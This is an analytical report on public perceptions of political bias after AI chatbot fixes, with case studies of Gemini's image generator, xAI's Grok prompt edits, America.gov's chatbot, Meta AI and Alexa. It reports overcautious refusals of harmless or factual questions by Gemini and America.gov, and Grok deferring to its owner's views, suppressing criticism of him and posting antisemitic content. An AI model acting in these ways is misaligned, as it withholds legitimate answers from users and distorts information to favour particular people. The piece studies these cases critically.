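Google did not publish its instructions, but OpenAI's earlier rule shows how this can happen. That rule applied whenever a request specified no race or gender. "A German soldier in 1943" specifies neither, so the software would treat it like "a firefighter", although the date and nationality imply much about the soldier's appearance. Suppose such a rule chose a white person one time in five and the tool returned four pictures. The chance that all four soldiers would be white is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so almost everyone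 who tried the request would get at least one historically implausible picture to post.

The second cause, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had grown more cautious over time and refused harmless requests because it wrongly interpreted them as sensitive. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* cites a report in the newsletter Stratechery that Gemini seemed to refuse every attempt to get a picture of a white man. Platformer blamed prompt rewriting for these refusals, while Google described them as a separate fault. Google didn't explain why the model had become more cautious or release anything that would let outsiders check either account.

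The refusals were probably harder to excuse than the pictures. A picture of a female pope could be a historical error, but a tool that refuses to draw one race while drawing others fits the one-sided pattern of refusals that Fisher and colleagues call biased.

Later research suggests that developers can largely fix the first fault. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested nine image generators on 60 descriptions of people, with 100 pictures for each. Some descriptions, such as "pope", settled a person's gender or race, and others, such as "CEO", left both open. The team scored two things:

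- **Precision** is the share of the genders or races shown that the description allows. A generator that shows both male and female popes scores 1/2.
- **Recall** is the share of the allowed genders or races that the generator shows. A generator that shows only male CEOs scores 1/2.

Most of the generators, including Google's newer Imagen 3, had high precision and low recall, meaning they rarely inserted diversity where it didn't belong but still produced stereotypes. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but was also the most prone to overcorrect. The researchers got the best results when they had a language model identify which attributes a description left open and then rewrote the prompt accordingly. The test was small, sorted everyone into four broad racial groups, and examined Imagen 3 rather than the Gemini app. Even so, it shows that a developer can reduce stereotypes without inserting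 diversity where it doesn't belong.

Someone still has to decide which descriptions leave race open. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, point out that audiences acclaimed the musical *Hamilton*, which cast people of colour as the Founding Fathers. They suggest there may be no agreement on which subjects should show diversity. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, asked whether there is any right way for Google's software to create fake pictures of Nazis.

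### Which part was the emergency patch

Google had tuned Gemini for diversity before the launch, so the pictures that angered people came from a planned design rather than a hurried fix. The emergency fix was to pause the feature, about a day after Google first admitted a problem. In the reports by Axios, Fortune and Platformer, critics attacked the pictures and the refusals, but nobody accused Google of taking a side by pausing the feature, which would have been hard to argue because the pause stopped pictures of everyone. The incident is therefore strong evidence that people can read a mitigation as ideology, but much weaker evidence about how they read hasty fixes.

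The Gemini case may be more closely connected to emergency fixes if the original tuning was itself rushed. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the people responsible at Google "probably weren't given resources" to do it properly in the time available. If this outsider's informed guess is right, the tuning resembled an emergency patch in that it was tested too little, although no public failure of Gemini had prompted it.

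Friedrich and colleagues write that Google's efforts to recalibrate the system led to excessive filtering of harmless requests. If so, a quick fix produced an overcorrection, which would be directly relevant here. But they cite Raghavan's post, which lists the refusals among the faults that had led to the pause and does not say that they resulted from a repair.

### Ideology or bad engineering

Critics who saw ideology in Gemini's errors had evidence beyond a few strange pictures. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* reported that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational". The *New York Post* put the story on its cover, and House Republicans shared the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America". The errors that these critics collected ran in one direction, whereas a random malfunction should also have produced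 some pictures of African kings as white. Krawczyk also acknowledged a deliberate choice by Google, writing that the company designed image generation to reflect its global users "as part of our AI principles" and would continue to do so for open-ended requests.

Others thought Gemini had attempted something reasonable and done it badly. A chatbot often has no information about who is using it or what sort of person they want to see, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits. Platformer thought Google's first statement strongly suggested "a bug rather than a policy choice". Axios argued that AI tools of the time could not distinguish between "show me a judge", where a user might want variety, and "show me a judge from the 18th century", where they might not. Meta's image generator had a similar fault, and *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs*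 (2024) reproduces that generator's pictures of Founding Fathers as people of colour.

Meta's pictures don't settle the argument, because two companies could share a political outlook as easily as a technical shortcut. The pictures of German soldiers are more informative. A developer trying to flatter minorities would be unlikely to show them in Nazi uniform, so these pictures suggest a rule that ignored context. That rule still came from a judgement about whom the pictures should show. Google intended the general policy but, as far as anyone can tell, not its most notorious results. Critics had good reason to say that Google had built a value into the product, but the evidence doesn't support the further claim that it wanted to erase white people from history.

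Criticism continued after the pause. From March to July 2024 the Media Research Center, a conservative media-monitoring group, questioned Gemini about American history, religion and global influence. NewsBusters' *Exposing Gemini* (2024) presents ten of the written answers as evidence of anti-American bias, and refers to the image incident by calling Gemini the "No Whites Allowed chatbot". The group's complaint had moved from images to text, which the pause did not cover. Because the group campaigns against liberal bias, its views are a poor guide to general opinion, but its report shows how an incident can frame later complaints about the same product.

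### What ordinary users thought

No known poll measured how ordinary users interpreted the Gemini pictures or the pause. Raghavan's explanation gave no figures for how many people had received such pictures or stopped using the app. Fox News' *'Left and woke'* reports street interviews in Nashville during the controversy, in which one man said he would "absolutely not" trust AI to answer his questions and another said he would. These interviews can't show how common either view was.

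The nearest survey came more than a year later and did not cover the incident. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025) reports that 39% of 1,000 Americans said generative AI was not a neutral tool, 35% said it was and 26% were unsure. The difference between 39% and 35% is within the margin of error. The question contrasted a tool that has built-in assumptions with one whose effects depend on how it is used, so someone could answer "not neutral" without thinking of party politics.

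Shaw and colleagues provide the closest evidence from people who used such a tool. They asked 29 students at one American university to make a collage of ten pictures on a subject of their choice, such as the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The students began with a plain image generator and then tried to improve the collage with three others. The first secretly rewrote their requests to add diversity, using instructions that had allegedly leaked from DALL-E. The second suggested more detailed wording for their requests. The third offered unfamiliar interpretations of the subject drawn from Wikipedia, with reasons, and let the student choose.

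The students felt less in control with the secret rewriting than with the plain generator, but they did not rate it as significantly less appropriate. Some rejected its pictures as inaccurate. One student, shown diverse Second World War soldiers, worried that such pictures could encourage "colorblind racism", a different complaint from the *New York Post*'s. Another liked seeing a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus because "that's just how it is".

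Most students preferred both of the tools that offered a choice. When they ranked the tools by control, 92% put the wording suggestions above the secret rewriting, and 86% put the Wikipedia interpretations above it. Since the wording suggestions had no political purpose, the students may have minded losing control of their requests more than they minded diversity. The experiment can't separate the effect of choice from that of the explanatory text, and students always used the plain generator first. It also measured neither perceived slant nor trust, and its sample of 29 students is too small to generalise from. But it suggests that a user can dislike a hidden correction without seeing it as partisan.

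### From pictures to procurement rules

The ideological interpretation became part of federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Trump wrote that one major AI model had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had trained it to put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. He also cited a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races. Trump named no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* linked the historical pictures to Gemini and to Meta's generator.

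Under the order, federal agencies may buy large language models only if they follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers and historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Under the neutrality principle, the hidden words in DALL-E 2 would be more of a problem than the same words disclosed. Disclosure would not excuse a false picture of the Founding Fathers, however, because the truth-seeking principle has no such exception. The order's leading example came from an image generator, but its binding rules don't automatically cover image generators because it defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses.

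The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in a memo of 11 December 2025. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias, but the memo requires less than that. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set a minimum of four items that agencies must request:

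- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies may request the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts, as extra information if they think the intended use calls for it. For image tools, agencies need to follow the guidance on documents only "where practicable". A critic writing for Lawfare objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and exempts existing contracts. However, the memo does tell agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

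By late 2026, agencies were applying the policy in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, had drafted a clause that repeated the order's language. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The clause is interim, and the law firm Wiley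 expected formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

The Pentagon stayed closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that on 20 October the department issued contract templates for enforcing the two principles and told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. Pentagon components may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

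The GSA clause also requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias in a model's output or makes it less truthful. This rule could apply to emergency patches, but a developer that patches a model overnight may not know whether the patch had either effect.

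## Grok's repeated prompt edits in 2025

Elon Musk has promoted Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, and in 2025 he complained publicly when its answers struck him as too liberal. Critics of Grok could therefore quote its owner as evidence of a political aim, whereas critics of Google's Gemini had to infer one from its pictures. xAI edited Grok's system prompt repeatedly that year, sometimes after one of Musk's complaints and sometimes to undo an earlier edit. Users of Musk's social network X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, so they often noticed the effects within hours.

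### February and May: edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, a few days after Grok 3's release, users shared answers in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said that the company had patched it. Users then found an instruction in the system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said that Musk "was not involved at any point".

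xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin argued that the system had worked because xAI let people see the prompt. He had a point, since users could read the instruction for themselves and did not have to deduce a slant from Grok's answers. But the instruction protected the company's owner and his political ally by name. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* (2025) reported that critics saw it as reputation management, especially as Grok was so permissive about most other subjects, including weapons of mass destruction.

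At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. These replies did not simply endorse the idea. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that one reply called it "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as "imagined". A test that scored each reply for balance might have missed the slant, which lay in raising the subject with people who had asked about something else.

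The replies stopped within hours, but xAI did not explain them until late the following day. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not name the person responsible or release the wording. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompts without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

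Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* (2025) noted that Musk grew up in South Africa and had often posted similar claims about violence against white people there, and that the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. Its columnist wrote, "I don't know why anyone would trust Grok after the past day". No public evidence shows that Musk made or ordered the change.

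Conservatives also complained about Grok that month. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, accused it of being "left leaning" and spreading propaganda after it described her religious affiliation as subjective, according to Benzinga's *MTG Picks a Fight With Elon Musk's AI Chatbot* (2025).

### July: a deliberate edit and its reversal

The July edits started with a June answer that Musk disliked, in which Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, although Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, notes that the answer was correct. On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Their suggestions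 included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke does not exist.

On Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines to its published prompt that instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Users soon noticed a difference, and one concluded that "they changed the code". Another asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, and Grok replied that it would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The user then asked the same question about Republicans, which made the pair a small test of even-handedness. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* (2025) reproduces Grok's reply that electing more of them "isn't inherently bad".

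On Tuesday 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic messages. It linked Jewish surnames to "extreme leftist activism", named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and stopped the bot's public replies. The company restored them when it apologised on Saturday 12 July.

xAI also had a problem with Grok 4, a new model it had released on 9 July as planned. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a subject such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. It had no instruction to do this. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so treated his views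 as a guide to its own.

xAI offered a similar explanation on 15 July and added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It also dealt with a leftover from the previous week. According to Willison's blog post of that day, users who asked Grok 4 for its surname could get "MechaHitler", because the model had no surname, searched the web and found jokes about the scandal. A second new line told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI described the prompt edit on Musk's opinions as a stopgap while it prepared a fix to the model itself.

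By 11 July, The Decoder had found the "politically incorrect" line again, this time in Grok 4's prompt, three days after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's. After the apology, xAI's revised wording called for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*, 2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* (2025) dates the line's return to 15 July. The dates probably differ because xAI's GitHub page lists prompts for both the chat assistant and the bot on X, and xAI did not always change them together.

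### Which instructions caused the antisemitic posts

xAI and Musk gave different explanations within a few days. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. On 12 July, xAI blamed a code change that had accidentally revived old instructions. It said that it had found the responsible lines through ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of the explanation. Many reporters had instead blamed the lines that xAI had added openly two days before the posts.

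| | Lines that reporters blamed | Lines that xAI blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" |
| Other instructions | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Reflect the tone of the post; reply like a human and be engaging |
| Active from | Sunday 6 July | About 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July |
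| Ended | 8 July | 8 July, after 16 hours |
| In the published prompts | Yes | No |

The timing favours xAI's account, because the published lines had been active for more than a day before the code change and the most notorious posts came after it. The instruction to reflect a post's tone would also explain why neo-Nazi accounts could so easily goad Grok into worse statements. It does less to explain the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, Grok sometimes made unprompted.

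The published line was later restored, which also provides weak evidence that it was not enough to cause the posts. If it had been enough, similar posts should have reappeared, but complaints about Grok 4 in mid-July were mostly about its surname and its searches for Musk's opinions. The evidence is weak because Grok 4 was a different model with other instructions around the line.

Both sets of lines may have contributed, since a model receives all its instructions together. Training may have mattered too. Ian Bicking, a programmer quoted in Willison's collected posts on Grok, thought it "very credulous" to blame the prompt alone, because a small prompt edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism. The American Prospect (2025) argued that training a model to be "anti-woke" brings out racism, cruelty and other antisocial associations in the language it has learned. Outsiders could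 not test either idea on Grok because xAI had disclosed little about its training. They also could not check the ablations, because xAI announced the conclusion without the results.

xAI deliberately told Grok to be willing to make politically incorrect claims, and removed that line on the day of the posts. xAI later blamed other lines, which had never appeared in the prompts it published. Outsiders cannot establish who wrote those lines, whether they returned by accident, or how much each set of instructions contributed to the posts.

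If xAI's account is entirely correct, the old instruction returned when it did by accident. But that instruction told Grok to offend one side's sensibilities, and someone at xAI must have written it on purpose, so the account rebuts only part of the charge of political steering.

The explanation also made xAI's main promise from May less credible. John Gruber, a technology blogger, wrote that publishing prompt changes had been the company's chief "trust us" argument, and added, "Turns out they don't publish all of them" (Gruber, 2025). Outsiders had used the published prompts to connect the rightward answers to a specific line almost immediately. But once they learned that other lines were missing, they could no longer assume that a harmless-looking prompt was complete.

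### Why each repair invited another

xAI's July edits began as a response to perceived left slant. Offensive output followed, and the company had to push in the opposite direction by deleting the line and suspending the bot. If the published line helped to cause the posts, this was an overcorrection in the strict sense. If the old code was wholly responsible, the first fix and the disaster merely happened close together, but users watching from outside saw the same sequence either way.

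An instruction to be less politically correct doesn't specify how far a chatbot should go. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that if "you turn the dial for politically incorrect", a flood of such posts follows. A developer can find out that an instruction goes too far by testing it, or by reading the public's complaints afterwards. A developer that relies on complaints will tend to adjust the chatbot back and forth in response to them, because satisfied people have no reason to post.

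FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a *New York Times* test which found that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right and about a third to the left. So people on each side could find real examples to support their suspicions.

Some users saw a rightward tilt in Grok, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Grok had always been more right-leaning than other chatbots and that the new prompt was more aggressive than the previous one.

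Musk and his supporters, by contrast, thought Grok was too woke. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in HeraldNet that X users had long made this complaint because Grok gave factual answers about vaccines and the 2020 election. TechCentral likewise found widespread accusations of woke bias on X, and argued that the facts on such subjects support answers that conservatives dislike. The July update did not satisfy these critics. Musk wrote that month that he was still "working on fixing" Grok's wokeness, and after xAI repaired the bot, some users complained that it had been "lobotomized" and asked for "MechaHitler" back.

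Trolls probably wrote some of those last complaints, and none of these reports shows how many people held either view. But they do show that even a fix as defensible as removing plainly antisemitic output looked like censorship to some people.

### How an owner's complaints change the reading of a patch

Users normally have to guess why a developer changed an answer, but Musk sometimes announced the reason in advance. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", which matched his own view (New England Public Media, 2025). His promise made it hard to put the change down to chance, as a user who had seen only the two answers might have done.

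The same prompt edit should look far more suspicious if the company's owner has just complained publicly. Suppose a company makes 100 prompt edits, 20 for political reasons and 80 for ordinary ones, and the owner complains publicly before 16 of the political edits and 8 of the ordinary ones. Then 67% of the edits that follow a complaint are political (16 of 24), compared with about 5% of the rest (4 of 76). The complaint would make no difference if the owner were equally likely to complain before both kinds of edit, for example because he objected to every factual mistake. But Musk's complaint in June was about an answer that NPR found to be accurate.

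People can also suspect an owner of being behind edits he had nothing to do with. Babuschkin said that Musk played no part in the February edit, and xAI described the May edit as a breach of its policies. Both statements may be true, but the edits suited Musk's interests or echoed his opinions, so people who knew his views had reason to doubt these accounts. Platformer quotes the writer Max Read, who argues that Musk's interventions may work against him because an AI known to be under someone's control deserves as much suspicion as a newspaper or cable channel.

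An owner's complaints about a chatbot also affect his supporters' trust in it. When Musk told his more than 221 million followers that Grok repeated the "legacy media", he gave conservatives a reason to distrust it before xAI had changed anything. The edit that followed gave liberals a reason to distrust it too. In 2024, Musk had also encouraged people to look for this kind of interference by joining the attacks on Gemini, as DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* recounts.

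### Whether the offensive posts alone explain the distrust

A simpler explanation is that people distrusted Grok because it praised Hitler, whatever they thought of Musk or his prompts. Some reactions fit this explanation, since the critics had reason to object regardless of American party politics. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had defended Musk earlier in 2025 over a gesture that many observers likened to a Nazi salute, yet it called the July update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

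However, users accused xAI of steering Grok before the Hitler posts. They objected to the February instruction when Grok had only left out criticism of two powerful men. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on the rightward tilt appeared on the morning of 8 July and does not mention the posts. Offensive content therefore cannot be the only reason people thought xAI was taking a side. These cases show that people perceived a slant, but not that they lost trust.

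Polls from 2026 confirm that xAI is in poor standing, but they don't show how much each cause contributed. In Morning Consult surveys presented in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), net trust in xAI (the share of Americans who trust it minus the share who don't) fell by 5.5 points between April 2025 and April 2026, the largest fall among ten leading AI brands. Among people aware of xAI, 37% distrusted it, making it the fifth most distrusted of 3,198 brands of all kinds.

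Several details weaken the link between the fall in xAI's net trust and the prompt edits. Net trust fell by almost as much for Perplexity (5.4 points) and Meta AI (5 points), neither of which was responsible for Grok's posts. About 80% of adults had no opinion of xAI, so its 5.5-point fall reflects the views of a small minority, although that is a large change among so few people. The survey asked about xAI, a name that some Grok users may not recognise. Masnick and Bode's Techdirt coverage also describes a different scandal in the winter of 2025–26, when Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. That might have reduced trust among people of any party.

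British figures show a wider gap. YouGov's *Have Grok's controversies left it trailing behind other AI brands* (2026) gives Grok a general impression score of −22.4, on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with an average of −1.2 for AI brands. Its score for quality, which covers perceived accuracy, was −19.6 against an average of −3.6. YouGov could not say whether the cause was Musk, the controversies or both.

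A split by party would be more informative, because disgust at Nazi posts should lower trust among Democrats and Republicans alike, while a belief that xAI was steering Grok to the right should lower it mainly among Democrats. The Axios Harris Poll 100 (2026), a survey of corporate reputations, found a widening partisan gap for X. But the gap also widened for OpenAI, from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026, with Republicans more favourable. Morning Consult found that Democrats' average net trust in the ten AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Most of that divergence came months after Grok's July edits and affected companies that had nothing to do with them.

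Usage data would not answer the question either, because people may keep using a tool they distrust. The share of Americans who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and it kept rising after trust in the industry began to fall. xAI's brand scores by party in the weeks around 14 May and 8 July 2025 would be a much better test. Morning Consult tracks brands daily, but its report gives only the change over the whole year.

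## Chatbots that stopped answering political questions

An operator can try to keep its chatbot out of a political row by stopping it from answering. Refusing seems like the most neutral fix available, because a refusal contains no claim that anyone could call left-wing or right-wing. Critics could quote Grok's posts and share Gemini's pictures, but a refusal gives them almost nothing to use. They can still ask whose claims the missing answer would have contradicted, and many people did when the US government's own chatbot began refusing questions on the day it launched.

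### America.gov's first two days

President Trump launched America.gov on Tuesday 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. For now, its chatbot only answers questions and links to official pages. The White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration runs it (Stan, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, 2026). It draws on about 29,000 government websites and uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok models.

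The America.gov chatbot contradicted the president on many subjects because official records contradict him. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) lists answers the chatbot gave the Associated Press. It said that federal sources showed no fraud large enough to change the 2020 result, that recent warming came largely from human emissions, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name Trump is trying to replace with "Department of War".

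Democrats were delighted when the chatbot answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of the answer with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", The Straits Times reported.

The refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of a felony, although both are matters of public record.

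Over the next day, reporters got different results, sometimes even at the same time. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, tracked answers to a question about grocery prices through the day on Tuesday. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, compared results with colleagues in other states on Wednesday. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale posted his own results that morning, which Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) summarises.

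| When | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | Have grocery prices fallen? | Answered | Legum |
| Tuesday, during the launch event | 2020 election, impeachment, felony conviction | Refused | Weissert |
| Tuesday afternoon | Have grocery prices fallen? | Refused | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answered | Legum |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020, January 6, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused | Lotz |
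| Wednesday morning | Who won in 2020? (asked by a colleague in Arkansas) | Answered | Lotz |
| Wednesday morning | Did Trump inherit the worst inflation in history? | Refused | Raw Story |
| Wednesday | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Refused | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | Answered | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday, late afternoon | Who won in 2020, January 6, Obama's birthplace | Answered | Lotz |

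The two inflation results appear to conflict. On the same day, Dale reported a refusal, while the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times carried, got a flat denial of Trump's claim. They may have asked at different hours and probably worded the question differently. Either difference could have changed the result.

### What could have caused the refusals

The most obvious explanation is that someone in the administration restricted the chatbot because its answers were embarrassing. The timing supports this, and so do the subjects, since grocery prices and impeachment have little in common except that accurate answers are awkward for Trump. But a single lasting restriction doesn't explain why the answers returned on Tuesday evening, disappeared for some users on Wednesday morning and were back for Lotz by late afternoon. The operator would have had to loosen and tighten the restriction,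 or apply it to only some users. Engineers might well do that in the first two days of a new service, but this explanation is hard to test because unseen changes could account for almost any sequence of results.

The chatbot's refusals varied in wording. On Tuesday it declined "political questions". On Wednesday it told Lotz that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results", and told AFP that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". A word filter normally returns one stock message, so the variation suggests that a model was composing each refusal, perhaps under a general instruction to avoid politics. Such an instruction could have been there from the start.

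If it was, chance could account for some of the inconsistency, as David Nesting, the former federal technology official, suggested to Lotz. "Who won the 2020 election?" is both a request for official information and a political question, so it is near the boundary of what a model treats as too political, and the reply may differ from one run to the next. Small differences in phrasing also matter more near that boundary. In Florida, one of Lotz's colleagues got different responses when asking who had won and when asking what federal sources said about it. But the chatbot refused to answer when Lotz asked what government documents said about January 6, so asking about official sources did not guarantee an answer.

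Chance alone explains Tuesday's results poorly. If the chatbot refused each borderline question 30% of the time, the probability of refusals on all four subjects that the Associated Press and Legum reported (the election, impeachment, the felony conviction and groceries) would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A 60% refusal rate would raise this to 13%. But the same reporters had got answers on about seven subjects, apparently before the refusals started, and at that rate the probability of seven answers would be 0.4⁷, or less than 0.2%.

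This calculation assumes that the replies were independent, which may be wrong. If a reporter asks several questions in one conversation, the model receives its earlier refusal along with the next question, which may make another refusal more likely. Reporters are also more likely to publish a striking run of results than a dull one.

Nesting's other two suggestions concern how the site handles questions. If it sent some questions to Gemini and others to Grok, two people asking at the same moment could get different replies. That could explain why the chatbot answered in Arkansas but refused in New Jersey on Wednesday morning. It would explain the switch during the launch only if the site also changed how it divided questions between the models, for example to cope with heavy traffic.

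Stored replies could repeat one random refusal to everyone who asks the same question in the next two hours, making it look like a deliberate policy. They could also hide a real change, because some users would keep getting an old answer after the operator had changed the instructions. But stored replies to different questions should expire separately. They don't readily explain why several unrelated subjects became off limits at the same time, or why refusals from Tuesday afternoon reappeared on Wednesday after a break.

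A change to the service during the launch therefore seems more likely than chance alone. Borderline questions, the use of two models and stored replies could explain Wednesday's mixed responses. Even if someone did change the service, the motive is unclear. An official might have restricted the chatbot to spare the president embarrassment, or an engineer might have done it to keep a site for passports and Medicare out of arguments about elections.

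### How observers filled the gap

The White House neither confirmed nor denied a change. It told reporters that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate federal information, which is consistent with all of these explanations. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the site's restrictions, and the chatbot replied that it could not share its internal instructions. No known disclosure has since settled the matter.

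Many observers inferred a deliberate change anyway, and some stated it as fact. Dale wrote only that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot. Raw Story used "reprogrammed" in its headline but attributed the claim to a fact-checker. Fortune ran the Associated Press report under a headline saying that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, although the AP wrote only that the site "began modifying its answers". Legum reported that the answers had returned, but wrote in the same article that the chatbot "was censored".

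Readers who saw only the headlines would have thought there had been a political intervention, though nobody had established that. The suspicion was still reasonable, because the president's staff had built the site, he had denied losing in 2020 for years, and the opposing party was using the chatbot's answers against him. As with Musk's complaints about Grok, people had reason to suspect a motive before they had any evidence of an edit.

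The government's own rules on AI bias may not cover this kind of change. The GSA contract clause that took effect three weeks later requires contractors to report changes that make a model less truthful. But it applies to companies that supply the models, and would not obviously require a government office to disclose instructions it wrote itself.

### Meta AI and Alexa in 2024

The companies admitted what had happened in the two best-known earlier cases. Meta had programmed its chatbot to decline questions about the attempted assassination of Trump, but the chatbot sometimes denied that the attempt had happened. Kaplan called the denials hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that a model presents as fact, and conceded that Meta should have updated the answers sooner.

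Meta's chatbot refused to discuss the event with most users, which made its denials to the rest that the event had happened look worse. Varied errors about a new event would have made the chatbot look unreliable, but the refusals and denials together made Meta look as if it was hiding something, even though it had blocked the topic to prevent such false answers.

In September 2024, users posted videos in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, gave reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but declined to give any for Trump, saying that it did not promote candidates. Amazon called this an error and corrected it. Alexa reportedly relied on manual overrides, replies that staff write in advance for particular questions. Staff had written them for Trump and Biden, but not for Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate that summer.

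If that account is right, Alexa became one-sided without anyone changing how it treated either party. Amazon's rule was even-handed while Biden was running but went out of date when he withdrew. The case is unusual because refusing to answer caused the apparent slant, and Amazon could remove it by refusing more questions. Anyone with an Alexa device could easily demonstrate the fault by asking two questions that differed only in the candidate's name.

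### Equal silence, factual questions and the operator's stake

The three cases differ in ways that affect how much suspicion each refusal deserved.

| | America.gov | Meta AI | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
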